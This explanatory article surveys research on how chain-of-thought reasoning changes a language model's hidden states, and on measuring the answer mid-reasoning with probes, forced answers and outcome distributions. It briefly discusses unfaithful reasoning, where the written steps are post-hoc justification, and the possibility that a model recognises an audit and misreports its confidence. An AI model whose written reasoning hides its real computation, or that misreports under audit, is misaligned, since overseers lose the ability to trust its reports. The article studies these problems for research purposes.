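# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning changes a language model's internal state before it states its answer, and how this is measured

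## What changes inside a language model when it writes out its reasoning?

A large language model writes by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Since 2022, developers and users have got better answers to hard questions by having the model first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The answer could already be present inside the model before the first word of reasoning, or it could settle early in a text that runs on for pages, even though the text reads like somebody working the problem out. Researchers investigate this by measuring the numbers inside the model and by altering the reasoning text.

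### From prompts to reasoning models

Language models wrote out intermediate computations before the term "chain of thought" existed. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an earlier version called "scratchpads", aimed mainly at computer programs. The term took hold with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). They put a few solved examples before each question, which was common practice, but added the working to each solution. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while theirs first notes that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), reached the best score then known on GSM8K,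 a collection of grade-school math word problems. Small models gained nothing. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then found that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer helped a good deal even without examples.

Today's reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being asked, because their developers train them to, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version of this training in which the reward depended on a correct final answer and on putting the reasoning between the right tags, but not on what the reasoning said. Over training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b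 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of those two models writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average.

### One question on its way through the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, for example, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 2,880 numbers in each vector and 36 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the vector and adding its result back in. One part of the layer, attention,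 moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. Another part, a small neural network, works on each position separately. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the final "is" can therefore hold a lot of information about "Dallas" and "capital". The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the hidden state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. Haiku completed the sentence with "Austin".

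A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can answer "Austin" without mentioning Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of internal components that represent Texas and lie on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed this group and switched on the matching components for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A single pass through the layers can therefore contain a reasoning step that doesn't appear in the output, although the fixed number of layers limits how many such steps it can contain. The example shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present the successes.

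### The loop

To write more than one token, the system picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the whole sequence of tokens after k rounds, M is the model together with the choice of a token, and ⊕ means appending. They compare it to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who may add one word before each reset. Whatever the person needs later has to be recoverable from the board. Real systems do keep stored intermediate results (the key-value cache) between rounds, but only to save time, since the model would compute exactly the same results again from the tokens.

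The analogy understates how much information carries over. At each later position in the text, the model uses the hidden states from earlier positions, which hold much more than the words that appear there. The words determine all of this information, but a reader can't see it in them.

### Why the plain answer is yes

Writing out reasoning changes a language model's internal state before it answers, in the plain sense that each written token adds a position with its own hidden states, which every later position can draw on. The states at earlier positions don't change, because the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026).

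*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different token sequences almost surely leave a model in different final hidden states. The proof treats the squared distance between those states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is very smooth (real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that keep the two states apart. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of landing in the set where the distance is zero, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not move them into it.

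The guarantee has exceptions, such as two tokens with identical starting vectors, or quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid. OpenAI quantized most of gpt-oss's weights, so the guarantee does not strictly cover every model in use. Still, Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two sequences with the same state. However, their theorem sets no minimum size for the difference between states, so a change far too small to affect any answer would satisfy it.

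Conversely, the same model given the same tokens computes the same hidden states. Randomness enters only when the system samples a token from the model's probabilities, as *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) notes in comparing kinds of generative model. Two runs of the same question can therefore end in different answers because different tokens were sampled.

In practice, a model can produce different texts from the same prompt even when the most probable token is always chosen. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times this way and getting 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add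 them, so the result depends on the order of addition, and that order varied with how many requests the server was handling at once. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

### Two changes that are easy to run together

The instruction to reason is part of the prompt, so it changes the hidden states before the model writes anything. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) isolates this effect by recording the hidden states at the last prompt token, here called the pre-reasoning state, under three instructions: answer directly, think step by step, or write an unrelated stream of consciousness. The model has produced no output at that point, so any difference must come from the wording of the prompt. The line "Reasoning: low" in a gpt-oss system prompt also takes effect before any output. The written reasoning steps affect the hidden states later, and their effect builds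 up token by token.

Wei and colleagues ran a control in 2022 that helps to tell the two apart. They moved the worked reasoning in their examples to after the answer, so the model still read that reasoning in its prompt but had to answer before writing any of its own. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell back to about the level of ordinary prompting. In another control, the model wrote only dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed, and did no better. For those models, at least, the benefit depended on writing real steps first. But they were 2022 models without any training in long reasoning, and the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) interprets some later findings as suggesting that the meaning of the steps may matter less than the computing time they provide.

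Every token therefore changes the model's internal state, which is rather uninteresting by itself. Researchers disagree about whether these changes carry new information about the answer, and measuring that requires first defining "information".

### Entropy and information

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Suppose a model faces a multiple-choice question and puts 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the other three. The favourite contributes about 0.04 bits and each of the others about 0.07, for a total of roughly 0.24 bits. With 0.25 on every option the entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pick out one of four equal possibilities.

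The formula gives the next-token entropy when applied to probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the answer entropy when applied to probabilities over the possible final answers. These can differ, since a model could be almost sure of its answer and still be evenly split between opening with "The" and opening with "To". It is also hard to decide what should count as the model's "answer" before it has written one. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because the 0.97 may be on a wrong option. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, prove that answer entropy can fall without the correct answer gaining any probability on average.

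The mutual information between X and Y is the average drop in the entropy of Y from learning X: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If the four options are equally common as answers across a large set of questions, the answer has 2 bits of entropy. If knowing the hidden state leaves 0.24 bits of uncertainty on average, the hidden state carries 2 − 0.24 = 1.76 bits of information about the answer.

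Applied directly to reasoning, this definition implies that a chain of thought can never add information about the correct answer. A mathematics problem determines its own solution, so the prompt already contains all the information about the correct answer. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the pre-reasoning state almost surely identifies the prompt, so it contains all of that information too. By the data processing inequality, no computation on X can raise its mutual information with Y. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't help explain what reasoning changes.

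Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a limited family of predictors, as the drop in uncertainty that the best predictor in the family can achieve. Their example is an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, yet an ordinary reader learns nothing from it. Computation can create this usable information, as decryption does here. Working through a problem in writing could do the same, by turning an answer that the prompt only implies into one that is easy to read off.

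Writing out reasoning is of limited help, though, when the model lacks a fact it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that turning on reasoning did not help two Qwen3 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, perhaps because the models had not stored the facts well enough.

A written token can add information, even in the strict sense, about the answer the model will eventually give, as distinct from the correct answer, because the token is the result of a random draw that had not yet happened when the prompt ended.

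### Probes and AUROC

Researchers can test for usable information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from hidden states, such as whether the final answer will be correct. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, before today's language models existed. A linear probe commonly multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on some questions and test the probe on others. If it predicts well on the new questions, the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

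Papers often report the score as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a probe predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.8, then given a random question the model gets right and a random one it gets wrong, the probe scores the first higher 80% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that always predicts success is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is still 0.5.

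### Faithfulness

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A text can be convincing, and even logically valid, without being faithful. Levy and colleagues show that a text can also help produce the answer without being faithful, using the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that arises in counting problems. The program computes each number from the ones before, writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but they don't explain how it does so. The program could also add ten to each number it writes and subtract ten when it reads the number back. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be misled.

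*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how the prompt affects the answer. In faithful reasoning, it does so through the written steps, while in unfaithful reasoning, a shortcut bypasses them. Reading the text isn't enough to tell which happened, because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, a perfectly consistent chain may still be a justification written for an answer that came from elsewhere. A stronger test is to change a middle step so that it no longer fits the question, then see whether the answer follows the altered step or the original question.

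## What counts as the model's answer before it has written one?

Researchers can measure a language model's answer partway through its reasoning in several ways. They can make it answer immediately, let it continue and record its final answer, read its hidden states, or ask how confident it is. These methods can give very different results, so the statement that a model "already knew" the answer means little unless we know which method it is based on.

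### Five measurements

Let q be the question, let c₁…cₖ be the first k reasoning steps (a step can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph), and let a be one of the possible answers.

| Quantity | Definition | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | d(a) = P(a ∣ q, "answer at once") | One very short run | Text; output probabilities save repeated sampling |
| Forced answer | fₖ(a) = P(a ∣ q, c₁…cₖ, "the final answer is") | One short run per cut | The ability to insert text into the model's own turn |
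| Outcome distribution | pₖ(a) = P(eventual answer is a ∣ q, c₁…cₖ) | Many full continuations per cut | The same |
| Probe's reading | rₖ = σ(w·hₖ + b), where hₖ is a hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1 | Labelled examples and training, then almost nothing | Hidden states, so in practice the model's weights |
| Reported confidence | The figure the model writes when asked how likely a is | One short run per question | Text |

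*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) gets a forced answer in a typical way. It cuts off the reasoning, appends "The final answer is" with an empty box, and takes the model's most probable completion. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does much the same after each reasoning step to track the model's confidence in its final answer. A forced answer taken before any reasoning is written is close to the direct answer but not identical, because the direct answer comes from a prompt that tells the model not to reason.

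The outcome distribution, written out in full, is

pₖ(a) = Σ P(rest ∣ q, c₁…cₖ) × P(a ∣ q, c₁…cₖ, rest)

where the sum runs over every way the reasoning could continue. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define it this way and estimate it by sampling continuations. They keep the whole distribution instead of reducing it to its entropy, which is the same whether a model is 98% likely to end at "even" or 98% likely to end at "odd".

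Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled from each token of a chain and from its likely alternatives, and found single tokens at which the distribution over final answers changed abruptly. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, estimated that this method takes millions of tokens for one chain. Taking fewer samples makes the estimates noisier. With 20 continuations, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 50% will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many continuations. A sudden jump in the estimates along a chain may therefore be due to chance. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute. It assumes that the distribution stays constant or drifts slowly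 between a few sharp changes, and it pools the samples within each stretch.

What a probe measures depends on its labels. Researchers have trained probes to predict the correct answer, the model's eventual answer, the answer it gives when forced to answer at the point being probed, or the distribution over its possible final answers. A good score on one of these targets doesn't imply a good score on the others.

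### A model that knows and doesn't know

Suppose a model must say whether a string of 60 zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. If it has to answer immediately, it gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 50% each, so its direct answer has an entropy of 1 bit. When it can count in writing first, 98 of 100 sampled chains end in "even", so the outcome distribution before the first word has an entropy of about 0.14 bits.

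The model's direct answer is a guess, while its outcome distribution puts nearly all the probability on one answer. Both figures are correct, because the direct answer includes only what the model can work out before it writes anything. The outcome distribution also includes the counting the model has yet to do, so it largely measures how reliably the model counts.

The outcome distribution and the forced answer differ for most of the chain. After the model has correctly counted 30 digits, the forced answer is still 50/50 because the other 30 could change the result. It becomes informative only when few enough digits remain for the model to finish without writing out the steps. If the model miscounted at digit 20 and never corrected the error, the outcome distribution would shift from "even" to "odd" at that digit, while the forced answer would stay at 50/50.

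Baram Sosis found roughly this pattern in real models, in the forum post *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Sosis tested Qwen1.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters and no reasoning training on elementary arithmetic questions with three options. Sosis cut each chain after every sentence, and at each cut sampled ten continuations and separately forced an answer. When the original chain was right, nearly all the continuations were right too, wherever they started, except in the smallest model. But the forced answers were barely more accurate 60–80% of the way through the chain than at the start. Linear probes for the eventual answer stayed near chance until the chain computed the number, and by then they were in effect detecting a number that was already there.

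Sosis tested whether models update a belief about the answer as they reason, and found little evidence that they do. Probes trained on the forced answers, instead of the eventual ones, had largely learned that the models favoured certain option letters at certain points in the chain. These probes had a lower error and seemed to show beliefs converging partway through, but most of the effect disappeared when Sosis balanced the letters.

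A forced answer should stay near chance on any problem that resolves only at its last step, so near-chance answers don't show that these models failed to track their progress. The models may have represented the running total accurately, and a probe for the final letter would have missed it.

### The outcome distribution is a martingale

Averaged over the steps that the model might write next, the outcome distribution after the next step equals the outcome distribution now:

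E[pₖ₊₁(a) ∣ q, c₁…cₖ] = pₖ(a)

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The present value pₖ(a) has this property because it is an average over all continuations. If we group those continuations by their first step, average within each group, and then average the groups weighted by the probability of each first step, we get the same number.

Suppose that in the parity count the model has a 96% chance of counting the next ten digits correctly, after which "even" is certain, and a 4% chance of losing its place, after which "even" and "odd" are equally likely. The average probability of "even" is then 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, the same as its present value. The average entropy, however, drops from 0.14 bits to 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 bits. Entropy can rise on an individual chain, as it does here to 1 bit when the model loses its place, but the average can't rise,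 because the average drop equals the mutual information between the next step and the eventual answer, which is never negative. A fall in the average entropy of the outcome distribution is therefore not a discovery about reasoning, but experiments can measure how quickly it falls and at which steps.

The rule requires that the chain come from the same random process as the continuations. Sosis's experiment didn't meet this requirement, because it generated the original chains by always choosing the most probable token but sampled the continuations randomly. Selecting chains afterwards also breaks the rule. Among chains selected because they ended correctly, the probability of the correct answer tends to rise as a result of the selection.

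This rule does not apply to forced answers. In the parity count, the probability that the forced answer is "even" predictably rises, on average, from 50% at the start to 98% at the end.

### Commitment and verdict

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, apply this difference to a practical problem, which is when a reasoning model should stop. Their "commitment", πₜ, is the probability that the forced answer at step t is correct. Their "verdict", Φₜ, is the probability that the eventual answer will be correct, so it is the outcome distribution's value for the correct answer and a martingale. (Despite its name, a high commitment doesn't mean that the model will stick to its answer.)

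The commitment can drift. Let bₜ be the change in it that one should expect over the next step. When the chain ends, the forced answer and the final answer are the same thing, so commitment and verdict meet. Adding up the expected changes between now and then gives

πₜ − Φₜ = −E[bₜ + bₜ₊₁ + …]

The commitment minus the verdict is the accuracy the model can expect to lose by continuing to reason. Stopping helps when this difference is positive. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. The answer available now is right 75% of the time in the first chain and 25% of the time in the second, so the model should stop the first and continue the second. A probe that predicts only eventual correctness can't tell the two chains apart, however accurate it is.

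Their main experiment used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain of thought so far, ended the reasoning in the copy and made the model give a forced answer, while the original chain continued unchanged. For each chain with a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens, they sampled four new continuations from the first point where the forced answer was correct. They selected these 379 points without looking at how the original chains ended.

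The forced answer was correct at all 379 points, so any wrong answer in a continuation was a loss from further reasoning. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points. A few problems accounted for most of the losses. At the 12 points whose original chains had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

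In a second test, Zhou and colleagues tried to make the two quantities differ. At 90 of these points, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to admit an error and gave a wrong answer as the right one. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it still ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. Someone who saw only the forced answers would have concluded that the model had changed its mind, but in most cases it had not yet checked the planted sentence.

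The study also explains the common finding that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Plots of accuracy against length usually average over only the chains still running at each length, and easy problems finish early. For the 1.5B model on the harder MATH-500 levels, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues split this drop into a gain of 8.5 points within the chains that kept going and a loss of 16.8 points because the chains that finished, and so left the average, were disproportionately correct.

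All of this evidence comes from mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The commitment also depends on how one forces the answer. When Zhou and colleagues cut chains off without a forcing phrase, 69% of them produced no answer. For the rest, the two methods agreed 85.7% of the time on whether the answer was correct. The martingale rule also doesn't carry over to a trained probe, because a probe only approximates the verdict, and its errors can drift predictably even though the verdict can't.

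### The secret number

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers a model with instructions to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. A person in its place would have picked 7 at the start. But if one plays the game again with the same prompt, every run consists of the same tokens up to and including "DONE", and is therefore in the same state at that point. If one run later produces a 7 and another a 3, the difference must have arisen afterwards, when the system sampled the answer. (The rounding differences that Thinking Machines measured don't affect this, since they don't come from any choice.)

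Shkolnikov tried this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with ten numbered options, and the later answers spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret option, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on it. When a sampled choice was in the text, later answers matched it about 99% of the time. The models could therefore keep to a choice, provided that some token recorded it. Luo and colleagues had earlier asked models for their secret at different turns and interpreted the changing replies as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift when the models had only been told to choose, and it almost disappeared when the prompt contained a choice.

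The argument rules out a choice that differs from run to run, but not a preference that every run shares. If a model answered 7 every time, the 7 could well have been present at "DONE". *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) also points out an exception for systems that keep hidden reasoning between turns. A model could write its number in that reasoning without the user seeing it.

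A chatbot's behaviour alone may not reveal whether it has chosen a secret answer. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) made this point about the game of 20 questions, which a chatbot can play without choosing an object, as long as some object fits all its answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated this for Bulls-and-Cows, where a host hides a five-digit number and scores guesses at it. One simulated host fixed a number in advance. The other scored each guess against a number picked at random from those still consistent with its earlier replies. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. Real chatbots are much worse than the simulated host at staying consistent without a fixed number. In each of five games, ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have chosen a number and contradicted itself.

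The same reasoning applies to a chain of thought. All runs of one prompt begin from the same pre-reasoning state. In the parity example, that state can contain a strong leaning towards "even", but not whether a particular run will be one of the two in a hundred that end in "odd". More generally, no forecast of the final answer from the state at step k can be more accurate, on average, than the outcome distribution pₖ. A spread-out pₖ is therefore evidence that the answer is not yet fixed at step k, while a concentrated pₖ is only weaker evidence that it is, since in the parity count pₖ is concentrated because of counting the model has not yet done.

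### Asking the model

Asking the model directly would take much less work. Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains short on logical problems and asked the model for its confidence in the final answer. They wanted to separate the parts of a chain that influence the answer from reasoning that merely sounds plausible. Another forum post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, objects that a model could recognise that it is being audited and report a plausible figure, whatever its internal state.

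Misreporting doesn't require any such strategy. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) replays the steps of two models on visual reasoning tasks and asks each for its probabilities at every step. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, converged less on the correct answer than a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, yet reported more confidence in the answer it chose. Rational beliefs are also a martingale, because a person who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested models against this standard in *Martingale Score* and found that their current beliefs predicted which way their later beliefs would move in event forecasting, value-laden questions and the review of academic papers. The martingale property is a theorem for the outcome distribution, but for stated beliefs it is a standard that models often fail to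 meet.

Another problem with both reported confidence and forced answers is that the question adds tokens, and the model answers from the state it reaches after reading them. Sosis similarly objected that forced answers show what can be inferred from a partial chain of thought, not necessarily what was going on when the model wrote it.

Probes avoid this because they don't change the text. *Exploring belief states* reports linear probes on Gemma-3 27B for 500 two-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test. The chains averaged 260 tokens. The probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's accuracy only in the last 10. Their labels were the correct answers rather than the answers the model went on to give, which would have lowered their scores wherever the model was wrong. Each probe also used the hidden state at a single position, which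 has about 5,000 numbers, and had only 500 independent questions to learn from. The poor results could therefore be due to the probes, and the post suggests trying ones that attend to the whole chain.

### Predicting the outcome distribution from hidden states

A perfect probe for the eventual answer would reproduce the outcome distribution. Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this distribution for Llama-3.2 3B Instruct on ten multiple-choice algebra questions. They scored the probes by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted distribution is exactly right. Giving every option equal probability scored 1.53, always predicting the most common outcome scored 0.85, and the best probe scored about 0.11.

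A probe could do this well just by picking up the meaning of the text so far, which another model could also use to predict the ending. To test that, Zur and colleagues ran the same text through Gemma-2 2B Instruct and trained probes on its hidden states. Those probes scored 0.19. Most of the predictive information was therefore available to a different model processing the same text. Llama's own states seemed to add a little more, but Llama is also the larger model and may simply represent text better. The researchers tested the probes on held-out token positions, not on new questions, which makes the task easier if neighbouring positions have almost the same outcome distribution.

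Zur and colleagues also steered the model by adding to its hidden states a vector that pushed towards a chosen answer. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. Partway through, the model wrote that it would now calculate the "loss". At that word, the outcome distribution shifted from "3% profit" to "3% loss", and steering towards "3% profit", which had worked fairly often until then, almost stopped working. Across the positions in this chain, steering success correlated with the probability that the model would have reached "3% profit" without steering (R = 0.57). They conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is undecided. However, the correlation comes from a single question. The word "loss" also remained in the text, where it could influence every later step, so the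 experiment can't separate a decision in the hidden states from the effect of the written word.

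## What do measurements taken just before the first word show?

Vera's *Intention Collapse* (January 2026) studies the pre-reasoning state. The title refers to the idea that a model builds a rich internal state from the prompt, then reduces it to a single sequence of words as it writes. Vera calls this state an "intention" but does not claim that models have conscious intentions.

### Three metrics

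At the last prompt token, Vera records the hidden states and the next-token probabilities, and computes three quantities from them.

Next-token entropy covers the whole vocabulary, and Vera takes a low value to mean "a more decided intention".

Effective dimensionality describes how the hidden states vary from question to question. Vera collects the states for all the questions in a benchmark and finds the principal directions of variation. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which is the variance along it. The participation ratio then counts how many directions matter:

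D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

With eigenvalues 4, 4, 4 and 0, D is 144 / 48 = 3, because three directions share the variance equally. With 10, 1 and 1, the total variance is the same, but D is 144 / 102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance lies along one direction. A single state has no dimensionality in this sense, so D can't show whether a model has an answer to a particular question.

Recoverability is the AUROC of a linear probe that predicts, from the pre-reasoning state, whether the model's eventual answer will be correct.

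### The experiment

Vera tested the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their weights rounded to 4 bits. Each model answered 200 questions from each of the benchmarks GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice mathematics problems). The models answered every question under the direct, step-by-step and stream-of-consciousness instructions in turn, the last of which Vera calls "babble". They always chose the most probable token.

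ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a benchmark published by Clark and colleagues in 2018. *Token Signature* (Liu, Xu and Li, 2025), which also used ARC-Challenge, cites Clark and describes it as difficult science questions. Vera describes it as abstract reasoning and cites a 2019 paper by François Chollet, which introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Vera's prompts ask for one letter from a list of choices, which fits the science questions and not the grid puzzles. The citation is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and the results are not evidence about abstract reasoning of Chollet's kind.

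The table gives the results for the direct and step-by-step prompts. An asterisk marks an AUROC whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 0.5. The last column gives scores on held-out questions, taken from a separate robustness check in the appendix.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (%), direct → step by step | Entropy (bits), direct → step by step | Probe AUROC, step by step | Probe AUROC in robustness check, direct → step by step |
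|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | GSM8K | 11.0 → 50.0 | 2.39 → 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| Mistral | ARC-Challenge | 68.0 → 66.5 | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.86* → 0.48 |
| Mistral | AQUA-RAT | 6.5 → 13.0 | 2.85 → 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.75* |
| Llama | GSM8K | 19.0 → 79.5 | 1.57 → 4.53 | 0.56 | 0.73* → 0.50 |
| Llama | ARC-Challenge | 55.0 → 45.0 | 0.98 → 4.27 | 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.50 |
| Llama | AQUA-RAT | 29.0 → 14.5 | 3.27 → 4.56 | 0.61* | 0.63 → 0.46 |
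| Qwen | GSM8K | 15.5 → 41.5 | 0.67 → 2.21 | 0.65* | 0.75* → 0.60 |
| Qwen | ARC-Challenge | 81.0 → 52.0 | 0.67 → 1.57 | 0.69* | 0.82* → 0.71* |
| Qwen | AQUA-RAT | 23.0 → 63.5 | 1.24 → 2.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.62 |

Average accuracy rose from 34.2% with the direct prompt to 47.3% with the step-by-step prompt, but accuracy increased in five cases and fell in four. All three models improved on GSM8K and did worse on ARC-Challenge.

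The step-by-step prompt lowered entropy in every Mistral cell and raised it in every Llama and Qwen cell. Vera calls these patterns "collapse-first" and "explore-then-commit". Both names describe a sequence, but Vera measured each prompt at a single moment, and the data don't show Llama or Qwen committing to anything afterwards.

The change in entropy was also largely unrelated to whether the instruction helped. On GSM8K, Mistral and Llama both improved greatly, but entropy fell by 2 bits in one and rose by 3 in the other. Llama's entropy under the step-by-step prompt was between 4.27 and 4.56 bits on all three benchmarks, although its accuracy rose by 60.5 points on one and fell by 10 and 14.5 on the others. In a first version of the study, which covered only Mistral and GSM8K, the correlation between entropy and correctness on individual questions was about 0.06. Vera therefore treats entropy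 as a signature of the prompt and the model family, not as a predictor of success.

Dimensionality is harder to interpret. In the first version, Vera defined it as the number of directions needed to cover 90% of the variance. Across five late layers combined, the step-by-step prompt had the highest value, 2.85, compared with 2.43 for direct answers and 2.25 for babble. Within single layers it had the lowest, 68 to 78, compared with 104 to 110 for direct answers. Vera suggested that a high value might mean "sprawl" within a layer but richness across layers. Allowing both interpretations means that almost any result would have fitted the idea that reasoning prompts enrich the state.

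The later version computes the participation ratio for each layer. Hidden states from 200 questions can vary along at most 199 directions, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in each state, so the estimates may be biased. Vera repeated the calculation on random subsets of 25 to 200 questions and found that the main differences between prompts remained. This makes the differences more reliable as descriptions of the hidden states, but does not show that they are linked to better reasoning.

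### An instruction is not yet reasoning

In Vera's theory, chain of thought lengthens a "thinking" phase, and the intention is the state at the end of that phase. But Vera's experiment measures the model's internal state before any thinking has taken place, so it measures the effect of the instruction and can't show what the reasoning itself does to that state.

The babble prompt doesn't help with this. Vera introduced it to control for length, since a model might benefit just from writing more text. But as Vera acknowledges in the later version, the length of a text can't affect a state measured before the model writes it. At that point, the babble prompt differs from the other two only in the instruction it gives.

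On GSM8K, the three prompts also end with different labels: "Answer:" for the direct prompt, "Solution:" for the step-by-step prompt and "Stream of consciousness:" for the babble prompt. A prompt's final words strongly influence the next token, so some of the difference in entropy may come from these labels. Testing several wordings of each instruction, all with the same ending, would show how much.

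The problem is worse on the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the step-by-step prompt ends with an empty "Reasoning:" label followed by "Final answer:". The most natural continuation is an answer letter with no reasoning. Vera lets the models generate up to 512 tokens in this condition, but they may not always have reasoned before answering.

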